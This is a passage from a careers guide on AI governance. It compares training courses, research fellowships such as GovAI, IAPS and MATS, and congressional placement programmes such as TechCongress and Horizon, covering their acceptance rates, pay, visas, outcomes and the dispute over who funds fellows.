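BlueDot claimed on its website in late 2026 that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. This claim is even harder to assess. Thomas-Walters complains that BlueDot does not define an impactful role, say how many people the percentage is based on, or explain its method. Comparing the claim with the 2022 result would not show whether the courses have improved, because the two use different periods and probably different definitions of success.

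A better study need not be expensive. Thomas-Walters proposes using the scores that programmes already give applicants to compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it. The two groups should be about equally able and keen, so a large difference in how many work in the field eighteen months later would probably be due to the programme. Researchers could find most of the outcomes online without a survey, though they would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the data. Many programmes take only a few dozen people and would have to pool their results, but BlueDot has thousands of applicants and is better placed to run such a study alone. Because BlueDot's readings are free to everyone, its study would mostly measure what the group and the network add.

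In the discussion under the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research mentoring programme for AI safety, replied that its main aim is to get strong people into the field as fast as possible, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. BlueDot makes a similar case for its 85. Speed is a benefit if the problem is urgent, but showing that participants moved faster also requires knowing how fast similar people moved without help.

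Thomas-Walters adds that a programme enlarges the field only if the employer could not have hired someone equally good. Otherwise it has only changed who got the job. This matters a great deal to the donors who pay for these courses but much less to an applicant, who benefits from being hired either way.

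## Short research fellowships

People who finish a part-time course usually know the subject better, but they have no research of their own to show an employer. A research fellowship pays them to produce some. GovAI's three-month Seasonal Fellowship took about 80 people in 2025, up from five in 2019.

### From the form to the offer

GovAI takes applications from anywhere in the world. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, both beginners and experienced researchers are welcome, but the most promising candidates will typically have relevant graduate study, research experience or a background in policy. Relevant fields include economics, computer science, biosecurity, China studies and auditing. GovAI's Washington fellowship is also open to promising undergraduates.

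Selectors look for clear writing and reasoning, knowledge that would help with work on AI governance, and judgement about which research questions are worth pursuing and can be answered in the time available. They also assess "team fit", which covers openness to feedback, intellectual honesty, comfort with uncertainty and a serious interest in a career in AI governance. Candidates who lack one of these strengths can still get in if they show signs of developing it.

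The London fellowship starting on 18 January 2027 shows how long selection takes. Candidates first sent in a written application, and GovAI asked some of them to take an automated abstract reasoning test of about 20 minutes. It scheduled a paid, remote work test for August 2026. Interviews and reference checks followed in September, and decisions in October. The summer round has much the same steps about half a year later. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* listed work tests in January, interviews in February and decisions in March, with a start on 8 June. Successful applicants therefore have two to three months to give notice at work, find somewhere to live and, if necessary, get a visa.

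The reasoning test is a recent addition. Applicants for GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* went from the written submission to a work test and then an interview. The reasoning test had been added by the next London round, the *Winter Fellowship 2026*, probably to reduce costs. GovAI pays everyone who takes the work test, and somebody has to read the results, whereas a computer can mark a reasoning test for thousands of people.

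No selection process of this kind is very precise. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* cites a senior researcher's retrospective ratings of how promising 60 junior AI safety researchers had seemed at first and how promising they seemed later. On a ten-point scale, the average changed by only 0.05, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, so many people moved by more than a point. The two who did best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". These are one person's ratings, probably of technical researchers, so they are weak evidence about GovAI's selectors. Still, candidates who narrowly miss a place have learned little about their ability. Rejection at the first form is stronger evidence, since that stage is easier to pass.

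### Three months in London or Washington

Fellows in London receive £12,000 (£1,000 a week), plus help with travel to the city, weekday lunches and a desk. Fellows in Washington receive more. GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26* offered $18,000 for the first round, which GovAI raised to $21,000 for winter 2027. Neither package includes housing, which will take a large share of the money in either city.

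For many applicants, visa rules matter more than pay. GovAI can sponsor three-month work visas for London, but applicants who need one must stay for some time in the country where they apply for it. It does not sponsor visas for Washington, so applicants to that fellowship must already have the right to work in the United States. Both fellowships are full-time and in person. GovAI makes some exceptions for senior people in London, and in Washington it may let think-tank researchers, government staff and other local professionals take part while keeping their jobs, on proportionally lower pay.

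Fellows on the research track choose their own subject. They spend the first two weeks exploring the field and then settle on a proposal with a supervisor from GovAI's staff or network, whom they meet weekly. This leaves ten weeks, a short time for someone starting from nothing, to do the research and write it up as a report, journal article, opinion piece or blog post. According to GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), some fellows used the time to extend earlier work, while others moved into entirely new subjects.

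One recent winter fellow was a British diplomat who had served in Hong Kong and trained for two years in Cantonese and written Chinese. He studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI, according to *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, a list of people at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank with a similar programme. His Chinese let him do a project that few AI specialists could have done.

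Fellows spend only part of their time on research. They also attend weekly seminars, question-and-answer sessions with experts and skills workshops, and they comment on one another's drafts. GovAI's research managers coach them on their projects and careers. According to an advert GovAI listed in late 2026, a research manager in Washington would take on about ten fellows from each cohort of roughly 20. GovAI also encourages fellows to talk to its staff and contacts about their next job, which is probably as useful to many of them as the paper they write.

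### How hard it is to get a place

GovAI reports 9,700 applications in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. It had 81 fellows in 2025, up 125% from the year before, which implies 36 in 2024. The acceptance rate therefore rose from about 0.37% to 0.45%. GovAI took more fellows in 2025 because it ran three cohorts instead of two and opened the Washington fellowship. Both rates are far below the 2% of 2019.

These rates are approximate. The director's note in the same annual report gives 74 fellows for 2025, not 81, which would lower that year's rate to 0.41%. The note refers to the "full-time" fellowship, so part-time fellows may account for the difference, but the report does not explain it.

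The applications and fellows counted for a given year also don't fully match, because people who start in January apply the previous summer, and the deadline for a June start can fall in the previous November. If all 81 fellows of 2025 had applied in 2024, the acceptance rate would have been 0.84%. Many of the 18,000 applications in 2025 were for places in 2026, when GovAI planned to take around 100 fellows, which would give a rate of 0.56%. The rate is below 1% on any of these assumptions.

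Finally, these rates are per application, not per person. If everybody applied twice in a year, 18,000 applications would come from 9,000 people, each with about a 0.9% chance of getting a place that year. The averages also don't describe a well-prepared candidate's chances. GovAI requires no degree or experience and accepts applications from anywhere in the world, so the total probably includes many people who were unlikely to get past the first stage. The number of people who reach the work test and the interview would be much more useful to applicants than the total.

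### What fellows do next

According to GovAI, about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship ends. Most of the others are in graduate study, temporary posts or other fields, including AI safety work outside governance. Fellows from 2025 have gone to the UK's AI Security Institute, think tanks such as the Institute for Law & AI, and companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

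The 60% is stricter than it may seem because it excludes fellows who go on to a doctorate in AI policy or a job making AI systems safer. GovAI does not say how many alumni the figure covers or how it traced them. Like the figures for courses, the 60% does not show how many fellows would have found the same kind of work anyway, and some had relevant jobs before they came.

The figure is also out of date. GovAI published it at the start of 2026, so it can describe only people who finished by about the start of 2025, when the yearly intake was 36 or fewer. For 60% of fellows to find longer-term jobs, the field has to provide about 22 jobs for a group of 36, 49 for 81, and 60 for 100. The careers of the 2025 and 2026 cohorts will be the first good evidence of whether employers have created enough suitable posts. GovAI has now built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, so it should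 be able to report the result.

### A track for people who do not want to do research

In 2026, GovAI opened its London summer fellowship to people who want to work in AI governance but not as researchers. GovAI cited growing demand for operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and people who deal with policymakers. Flynn had complained of a shortage of operations staff as early as 2017, but the fellowship had continued to train people mainly through research.

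GovAI's view of the market has some outside support. A review by Weronika Żurek, cited in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, concluded that AI safety is short of experienced operators, senior mentors, grant-makers and people who build up the field. Żurek also estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish research programmes in 2026. That estimate covers both technical and governance programmes, but it suggests that competent event managers who understand AI policy are rarer than junior researchers.

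The advert for the first round, GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, required fellows to propose their own projects and show how these would prepare them for a non-research career. But GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* reports that outside organisations, including the AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank), submitted projects for that round. From winter 2027, either GovAI or a partner pitches every project. The change makes sense because the host organisation gets help with something it needs, and the fellow leaves with a reference from a possible employer, which their own project might not provide.

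Past applied projects include organising a series of events, designing a training programme for policymakers, planning an AI safety organisation's outreach and brand, and building software to automate an office's routine work. Pay and selection stages are the same as for researchers. The main difference is that GovAI looks for signs of excellence in the applicant's own line of work, such as fundraising or communications, and expects the strongest candidates to have professional experience. New graduates may find the research track easier to enter, although the applied track is also open to them.

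The boundary between the tracks can confuse people who like policy but not academic writing. For summer 2027, GovAI tells anyone who wants to do policy research or explain research to policymakers to apply to the research track, because its researchers do their own policy engagement. It is too early to know whether the applied track leads to jobs, because its first fellows finished on 28 August 2026 and their one-year results will not exist until late 2027.

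### Other programmes

The closest equivalent is IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, which has research and applied tracks and room for up to 45 fellows. Fellows spend the first two weeks together in Washington and the other ten in Washington, in London or working remotely. IAPS matches most fellows with a mentor to work on one of the mentor's existing projects, whereas GovAI's researchers choose their own subject. IAPS might therefore be better for someone without a fixed research idea and GovAI for someone with a strong one, though IAPS accepts a few independent proposals.

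IAPS invites successful applicants to do a written task and a short pre-recorded interview, then a live interview in November. The selectors care most about judgement and an aptitude for understanding what AI will lead to. They require neither technical nor policy experience, though the competition includes people with a great deal of both. IAPS lists 28 fellows for 2026. Ten are senior fellows, including a former senior US Army official, a retired lieutenant colonel and a former assistant director-general of UNESCO. The other 18 include undergraduates, one of them in the second year of university. IAPS doesn't give the number of applications in its advert, so its acceptance rate is unknown. More than half of its last cohort extended the three-month fellowship by 4 to 12 weeks.

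MATS is strongest in technical AI safety work but also takes people for governance projects. Its governance track covers subjects such as testing AI models, setting standards for them, enforcing rules, and comparing policies and institutions. Applicants choose one or more tracks, take an evaluation for each, and apply to "streams", the research programmes of individual mentors or teams. The governance track does not require earlier work on AI safety, according to MATS's *Policy and Governance*.

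| Programme | Time and place | Pay | Visas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI London, winter 2027 | 12 weeks in person | £12,000 and help with travel | Three-month work visa available |
| GovAI Washington, winter 2027 | 12 weeks in person | $21,000 and help with travel | None; US right to work needed |
| IAPS, spring 2027 | 12 weeks: two in Washington, then Washington, London or remote | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows, with $3,000 more in Washington or London | No work visas; remote work possible from many countries |
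| MATS, autumn 2026 | Ten weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London | Stipend, with free housing and food, and travel | J-1 (US exchange visitor) visa covered |

People who need a visa can work in London through GovAI, in California through MATS, or remotely from home for IAPS. Remote IAPS fellows still need to arrange their own visa for the first two weeks, which are held in Washington, and IAPS provides only an invitation letter.

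MATS seems much easier to get into than GovAI. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round and about 120 (5.5%) received offers, according to *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?*, an unsigned analysis of the MATS selection data. That round covered both technical and governance work, and the rate for governance alone may be quite different. The comparison with GovAI is also unfair because MATS asks every applicant to name two referees, which probably deters some casual applicants. In the selection process, an AI language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short. Language models then graded the rest against set criteria, and mentors made the final rankings.

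MATS reports that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 are working in AI safety or security. This figure is not directly comparable with GovAI's because it covers a wider field, is not limited to longer-term jobs and measures a different length of time. MATS alumni are also mostly technical researchers, for whom there is more work.

ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, takes smaller groups and gives most of its places to governance. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24 people, with nine in AI governance, eight in technical governance and seven in technical safety. One fellow, a lawyer and former prosecutor, studied whether companies should face criminal liability for dangerous AI. Another, an undergraduate from Warwick, examined whether newer training methods make it cheaper to train a model on scattered computers, which would make it harder for governments to check who is building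 what. Others had spent a decade at Google or nearly as long at the United Nations. Astra, which the research centre Constellation runs in Berkeley, mainly interests technical applicants but also has a field-building track.

Some fellowships are for people who are already established. Tech Policy Press, a publication on technology and democracy, runs one for independent reporters and analysts. It chose ten fellows from more than 2,200 applications (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *Tech Policy Press Announces 2026 Fellows*), an acceptance rate below 0.5%, which is about the same as GovAI's. One of the fellows had written about technology and politics for 15 years, and another had founded India's Internet Freedom Foundation. The programme supports people with a record of published work, so a beginner would probably not be chosen.

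### Applying to several at once

Because the odds are so poor, many people apply to several programmes. The most detailed account comes from a student who blogs as yeedrag and who applied to seven AI safety programmes, all for technical research. The applications took about 61 hours in total and led to offers from Astra, ERA and SPAR, which is an unpaid online mentoring scheme. The MATS application took the longest, at 22 hours, and was rejected, while the successful ERA application took three and a half.

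This was a strong applicant, with a first-author conference paper and two enthusiastic referees. Technical programmes also differ from governance ones, but some of what yeedrag learned applies to both. The second and third applications took much less work than the first, because programmes ask similar questions and a polished answer can be reused. Astra accepted the references and the coding test from the MATS application. Querying a surprising result is also worthwhile. SPAR rejected yeedrag from every project, but two mentors who had held interviews were puzzled to hear this, and it turned out there had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked.

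Yeedrag's account of ERA also shows how misleading an overall acceptance rate can be. Candidates had 30 seconds to think before recording a five-minute answer to a question, and a few then had an hour-long interview that required a solid understanding of AI safety. Yeedrag recalls that about 20% of applicants reached the recorded stage, 3% reached the interview and 1% received an offer. If those figures are right, about one in three interviewees received an offer.

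Whether an application is worthwhile depends on how much the applicant values their time. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, an EA Forum post from the organisers of one such programme, provides a simple calculator for people put off by low odds. Suppose GovAI's first form takes two hours and an applicant has only the average 0.45% chance. If they value their time at £50 an hour, the form takes £100 worth of time, so the place would need to be worth about £22,000 to them to justify applying. If they enjoy the questions and count their time at only £5 an hour, it would need to be worth £2,200. For a serious candidate with a 3% chance, the £22,000 falls to about £3,300. The hardest number to estimate is one's own chance of success, and rejected applicants often have little information to base it on.

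Applying to more streams within a programme may also help. In the MATS data, mentors ranked 5.5% of candidates who applied to one or two streams, 18.7% of those who applied to three to five, and 29.5% of those who applied to 16 to 20. The analysis concludes that this is mostly because stronger candidates apply more widely, and that the extra benefit is small. That conclusion fits the data poorly, because candidates who applied to one or two streams had nearly the same average quality score as those who applied to three to five (1.29 against 1.37), yet mentors ranked them less than a third as often. When the analysis considers both factors together, the number of streams has a larger effect than the quality score. This does not prove that applying more widely works, since the score was designed for technical applicants and people with few suitable streams may have been a poor match. It is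 still a reason for a governance applicant to look for a third or fourth stream that fits.

Some people apply widely and still get no place. In *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships*, an undergraduate describes being turned down by every fellowship and summer research post they tried. One reply asked which programmes these were, how far each application had got, and what the CV looked like. The stage matters because repeated rejection at the first form suggests a problem with the CV or the choice of programme, while repeated rejection at interview suggests bad luck or poor preparation. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* proposes a grid, filled in with Claude's help and admittedly rough in its placings, that sorts programmes by how ready an applicant should be and by whether the work is technical, policy or general. The idea is still useful. An undergraduate,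 for example, might apply to SPAR, which took about 18% of applicants in the autumn 2025 round, before or alongside GovAI.

Some people take more than one fellowship. At least five of the 28 fellows at IAPS in 2026 had already done a programme elsewhere, including MATS and GovAI, as had at least four of ERA's 17 governance fellows. A second fellowship brings more income and another referee, but it is still temporary. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* features a woman who went from ERA to work with the UN and the US government, then held a one-year visiting post at GovAI as a Research Scholar, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. Although ERA chose a success to advertise, her fellowship was still the first of several temporary steps.

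## Government jobs and the fellowships that lead to them

A placement fellow in Washington can spend up to two years in a government office that makes policy, while a research fellow at GovAI spends three months writing about it. A non-profit selects, trains and pays the placement fellow, but the host office interviews them, decides what they work on and may hire them when the term ends. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, traces the arrangement to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits cover the salaries of fellows in Congress and the federal government.

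### Why Congress takes staff it does not pay

Congress has few specialists of its own. House committees, whose staff do much of the detailed drafting and investigating, employed 2,233 people in 1992 and 1,170 in 2023 (Lenhart 2026, *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*). Newt Gingrich became Speaker in 1995 after promising to cut committee staff by a third, and most of the decline came that year, when their number fell from 1,947 to 1,258.

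In the same decade, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced about 750 reports for committees over 23 years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* quotes Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calling the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

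AI has also become a bigger subject in Congress. In June 2026, two House members released a draft bill on the most advanced AI models that ran to nearly 270 pages. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that congressional aides often come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something about AI. That makes it easy for an office to accept a fellow who already understands the technology and costs it nothing.

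### TechCongress

Travis Moore worked for a House Democrat for six years and struggled to find experts on complicated technology questions. He founded TechCongress to supply them, modelling it on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellows, which brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. Moore recalls in Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* that people in Washington liked the idea, but that most people in the technology industry doubted anyone would give up a high salary to work full time in a congressional office.

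Some people did. TechCongress had placed 123 fellows by June 2025, and Roll Call put the total at 140 in February 2026. The classes remain small, with 14 fellows in 2025. TechCongress hoped for 20 in 2026 and widened its search to include experts in climate technology, criminal justice, space science and digital public services, but TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15. (Roll Call gives 16.)

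Fellows accept the fellowship before they know where they will work. They start with a three-week orientation on how Congress works and then interview with the offices that interest them. Victoria Houed applied in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection and ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House. She worked on a bill to bring broadband to underserved areas and helped write a report on competition in digital markets. That report probably came from the antitrust investigation that Lenhart describes, in which a House subcommittee collected nearly 1.3 million documents over 16 months and interviewed more than 240 people. Houed learned that a member's seniority, committee seats and place in the leadership mattered more than having good ideas.

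Ten of the 15 fellows in 2026 work for individual members and five for committees. Eight work for Democrats and six for Republicans. The other is with the House Appropriations Committee, and TechCongress gives no party for that placement. Whether a fellow works for a member or a committee matters to someone who wants to influence AI law. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, committee staff specialise and are more involved in writing bills, while members' own staff handle everything from scheduling to several areas of policy at once.

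AI appears in the job descriptions of nine of the 15 fellows. One of them works on AI and other emerging technologies for national security with Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, and another works on AI, copyright and surveillance for the Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee. Of the other six, one covers privacy for Representative Lori Trahan, a co-author of the 270-page draft, and another is helping the Appropriations Committee keep better track of its own proceedings. The fellowship is therefore a risk for applicants who would be unhappy working on anything except AI governance.

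By June 2025, 30 of the 123 fellows (24%) had become full-time congressional staff. If the 123 includes the 14 people who were still in their fellowships, the rate among those who had finished is about 28%. An office that likes a fellow may still have no job to offer, because a fellow costs it nothing and an employee takes up part of a limited budget. Fellows also go on to jobs outside Congress. Moore says that two-thirds of former fellows have moved into public service or non-profits. Houed went on to shape AI policy at the Commerce Department, then helped start a non-profit that works on government effectiveness.

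The fellowship can also help people who already work in policy. Lars Erik Schonander was briefing congressional staff for the Foundation for American Innovation and felt odd recommending policy without ever having worked on Capitol Hill. He spent his fellowship year with the Senate Small Business Committee, where he helped draft proposals for renewing a multibillion-dollar programme that funds research by small companies.

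### The Horizon Fellowship

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which also runs the workshop and Career Accelerator for newcomers, places more people than TechCongress in a typical year and sends them to more kinds of office. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, helped launch the think tank CSET. While recruiting staff there in 2019, he met many people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Zwetsloot explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that hiring them was risky and that it was often easier to teach policy people the basics of AI. He could advise the technical applicants but had few programmes to send them to.

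Horizon has had more than 100 fellows since its first class began in 2022. Most have backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. Applicants choose a track (executive branch, Congress or think tank) and one of three levels. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* gives the terms for the 2027 class.

| Level | Typical applicant | Base salary, per year | First term | Possible hosts |
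|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Less than three years of full-time work and no PhD; students can apply | $78,000 | Six months | Think tanks only |
| Fellow | At least three years of relevant work, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months | Federal agencies, Congress, think tanks |
| Senior fellow (new for 2027) | At least 12 years of work, with extensive leadership experience | $190,000 or more | 12 months | Federal agencies, Congress, think tanks |

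Fellows at every level also receive $17,000 towards benefits such as health insurance, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington, and they may be able to renew for a second term. Horizon places new graduates only in think tanks, so the fellowship will not take them straight into government. It does not recommend a particular degree or require policy experience, but competitive candidates can usually show knowledge of their technology through courses, jobs, research, policy writing or serious private study.

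The process takes about a year. Applications for 2027 closed on 30 August 2026. Candidates answered written questions, and those who got further had interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. The new fellows will train remotely and part-time from January to March, so they can keep their current jobs. They will learn how the federal government works, practise writing memos and finish with a weekend in Washington. In April and May they will approach the offices they like, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon, and most fellows start work in the summer. Nearly all find a host, and most receive several offers.

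People with government or policy experience who cannot wait that long can apply for Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places fellows in executive-branch offices as soon as possible.

In 2023 Horizon paid most fellows a base salary of $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000. The 2027 rate for the middle level is 24% higher. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that he did not want to pay so much that Horizon attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. The increase helps someone leaving an engineering job, but it makes the later move to an ordinary government post harder if official salaries have not kept up.

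Horizon reports that more than 90% of its former fellows moved into full-time work in policy and government, including jobs at the State Department and the Department of War. This figure is not directly comparable with TechCongress's 24%, which counted only people whom Congress hired, because Horizon's "policy" probably includes think tanks, where many fellows spend their terms. Horizon does not say how long after the fellowship it checked and, like the other programmes Thomas-Walters audited, had not followed up its rejected applicants. A fellow with ten years in biotechnology and a strong interest in government would have had a fair chance of a policy job without Horizon. Still, 90% is hard to explain by selection alone, given how risky Zwetsloot found it to hire such people straight from industry.

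### The dispute over who pays

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large donor to work on catastrophic risks from AI, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money reached the fellows through an organisation called Horizon. According to Lazzaro's summary of the findings, the three senators working with Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer on his inquiry into how to regulate AI each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal had another, who had come directly from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two committees that were helping to write AI rules.

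Some critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would immediately restrain technology companies. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that Open Philanthropy wanted the government to license AI developers, and that only a few large firms, all in its network, could cope with a licensing system. Her suspicion was understandable, since Blumenthal's committee had recently unveiled plans for licensing and Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Many of Politico's sources objected that it was a conflict of interest for a private donor to pay the people who advise legislators on a subject the donor cares about.

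Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the foundation was separate from Horizon. He said Horizon's founders were consultants to Open Philanthropy when they began the fellowship, but only until they could set up their own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. According to The New American, a conservative magazine hostile to the fellowship, he also denied that the foundation had any say in how Horizon screened, trained or placed fellows.

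Zwetsloot gave The Chronicle of Philanthropy a fuller defence the following month. He said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. Fellows and their hosts decide on the work, which had covered technology infrastructure in Africa, Russian biotechnology research and checks of AI tools for unfairness. One fellow had helped run a federal programme that gave out free Covid tests and masks. He added that people who had worked at large AI companies were sometimes quite critical of them.

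Zwetsloot's reply is a good answer to the claim that the donor gives the fellows orders. A member of Congress who dislikes a fellow's advice can ignore it or end the arrangement, and work on Covid tests does nothing for a campaign about AI risk. It is a weaker answer to the worry about which subjects receive free experts, because a donor can change what Congress pays attention to without ever speaking to a fellow. Open Philanthropy paid for specialists in AI and biotechnology, two fields it associates with catastrophe, and no donor on that scale was offering Congress free specialists in tenants' rights.

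The argument resumed in autumn 2025, when the Washington Examiner published *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, which looked for effects on policy. Many effective altruists support restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Two of Horizon's published profiles describe fellows who worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them, and both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which aimed to give American customers priority over foreign ones when buying the best chips. His office did not respond to a question about whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

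This is weak evidence of influence. Republicans who worry about China had their own reasons to restrict chip exports, and Banks may have chosen a fellow who knew the subject because he already planned to work on it. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which is consistent with Horizon's statement that it does not screen for ideology. A person close to Horizon said that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism and of export controls, and some have published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

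Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought the arrangement was improper whatever the fellows believed, because they were working on policies in which their funder had an interest. He described it as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". The conflict is real, but the description fits Horizon poorly, because export controls reduce chipmakers' sales and Horizon's main funding came from the foundations of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife. Open Philanthropy gave $2.9 million in seed funding, and Good Ventures gave $11.8 million in 2023. The couple seem to care more about the cause than about profit.

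Stretton's phrase better describes another case. In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft and Google were indirectly paying for AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. Both companies sell products that AI laws would regulate.

Kosar takes a reasonable middle position on outside fellowships. He thinks they do more good than harm, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government, but he asks why Congress relies on private money for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". Offices without fellows depend more on company briefings, which aren't neutral either, and Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025. Rebuilding something like the Office of Technology Assessment might cost about $100 million a year, according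 to one estimate in Transformer. That is a tiny share of federal spending, but voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff. Zwetsloot also agreed in 2023 that fellowships are too small to be a long-term solution and that government needs permanent experts.

The link to effective altruism has since become more awkward for fellows. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reported in September that several senior defence officials had attacked the movement. Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, called its ideology "dangerous". The officials were criticising the movement rather than the fellowship, and Horizon still offers an executive-branch track for 2027. But anyone who hopes for a political post in this administration will probably be asked who paid for their first job in Washington.

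### Applying for a government job directly

Some people skip fellowships and apply directly to agencies or congressional offices. Agencies employ both political appointees and civil servants. The White House chooses the appointees, who shape strategy and usually leave with the president. Civil servants carry out policy and stay from one administration to the next. 80,000 Hours does not generally recommend a low-level civil service job as a first step into AI policy, because promotion to a senior post usually takes a long time. It is more positive about the civil service for people who are already senior or have built a strong record elsewhere.

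The federal civil service has also become a less secure place to start. *2025 in review* (2026), from the Partnership for Public Service, an advocacy group for government workers, describes mass layoffs and badly depleted agencies. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the closure of the Presidential Management Fellows Program, which had brought people with graduate degrees into federal agencies since the 1970s. In December 2025 the administration announced the US Tech Force, a program to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. It suits engineers who want to build government software and data systems more than people who want to write rules for AI companies.

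Congress is often a quicker way in. 80,000 Hours recommends starting on the personal staff of a member who is active on AI, then moving to a committee after building a network and gaining some experience. Helping on an election campaign can lead to a job if the candidate wins. Networking matters a great deal, and newcomers may need 20 or 30 informal conversations to find out which jobs would suit them. The long hours are hard on staff, but high turnover creates vacancies.

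Early 2027 should be an unusually good time for Democrats to look for committee staff jobs, because their party takes control of the House in January and the majority gets most of those jobs. Republican committee staff will lose jobs for the same reason. Lenhart wants the incoming leadership to go further and rebuild the professional staff that Gingrich cut, but notes that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, left this out of the priorities in his letter to colleagues.

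State government jobs are less competitive than federal ones, and states move faster. In 2026, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills by June. 80,000 Hours suggests that a job is likely to matter most in California, New York, Texas, Florida or Washington state. A federal law might override state AI laws, but experience drafting and passing them would still be valuable to an employer in Congress.

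The best-known employers outside the United States are small. The European AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and their American equivalent had only 85 non-technical FTEs between them in McAleese's count, fewer than the number of fellows GovAI planned to take in 2026. The British government has exempted the AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits so that it can compete for technical experts, and its technology department offers year-long secondments to people from industry. A GovAI fellowship is one way to become known at the AI Security Institute.

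### Citizenship, security clearance and party

Most US federal jobs require American citizenship. Some congressional offices can hire permanent residents (green card holders), but these jobs are competitive and even harder to get without citizenship. Horizon requires only that fellows be eligible to work in the United States and live in the Washington area, according to a notice from Rutgers University. But many of its host offices have stricter rules, so fellows without citizenship will have fewer hosts to choose from and fewer permanent jobs open to them afterwards.

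EU institutions, including the AI Office, normally hire only citizens of member states, which has excluded most British applicants since Brexit. The British civil service is more open, because Irish and Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK can apply for most posts.

Jobs in intelligence, defence and some other areas of national security also require a security clearance. The government investigates the applicant's background, which can take many months. Current use of illegal drugs will generally rule a person out, and this includes marijuana, which is illegal under federal law even in states that allow it. Past use can complicate the process. Anyone considering such work should know this long before applying, particularly students, who may be years away from a job that requires clearance.

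Party ties also limit which government jobs a person can get, though not through any formal rule. Nearly all congressional jobs are partisan, and employers can look up political donations. Someone who has donated to or worked for one party may be unable to get a job with the other, and has little chance of a political appointment while the other party holds the White House. TechCongress and Horizon place people with both parties, but a fellow who spends a year in a Democratic senator's office may still be seen as a Democrat.

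80,000 Hours recommends junior think tank jobs to people who later want to work in Congress or the executive branch, because think tank staff can publish and meet officials. Many think tanks also employ people who are not American citizens, so foreign nationals who cannot take a federal job can do much the same work there.

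## Think-tank and research-institute jobs

Researchers at think tanks and institutes usually progress through about four levels: research assistant or analyst, associate, fellow and senior fellow. Assistants help with other people's projects, and senior fellows decide which projects to run. People with no experience can normally enter only as assistants or analysts, and specialist AI governance organisations offer few of these posts. Employers use the same title for very different levels, so the experience they ask for is a better guide to a job's level than its title.

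### What people do at each level

RAND's *Bachelor's Level Research Assistant* post is the clearest opening for a new graduate. RAND is a large American non-profit that researches policy on subjects from health to defence. It advertised the post in December 2025 for a start the following summer, so final-year students need to look for it months before they graduate. Assistants merge datasets, run regressions, review literature, take notes and draft slides for teams of experienced researchers. RAND asks for a technical bachelor's degree, such as computer science or economics, and no more than a year of research experience. An assistant may not get much AI work, because the job also covers space policy, military staffing and infrastructure. The post lasts three years at most. More than half of RAND's research staff have PhDs, so many assistants probably leave for graduate school.

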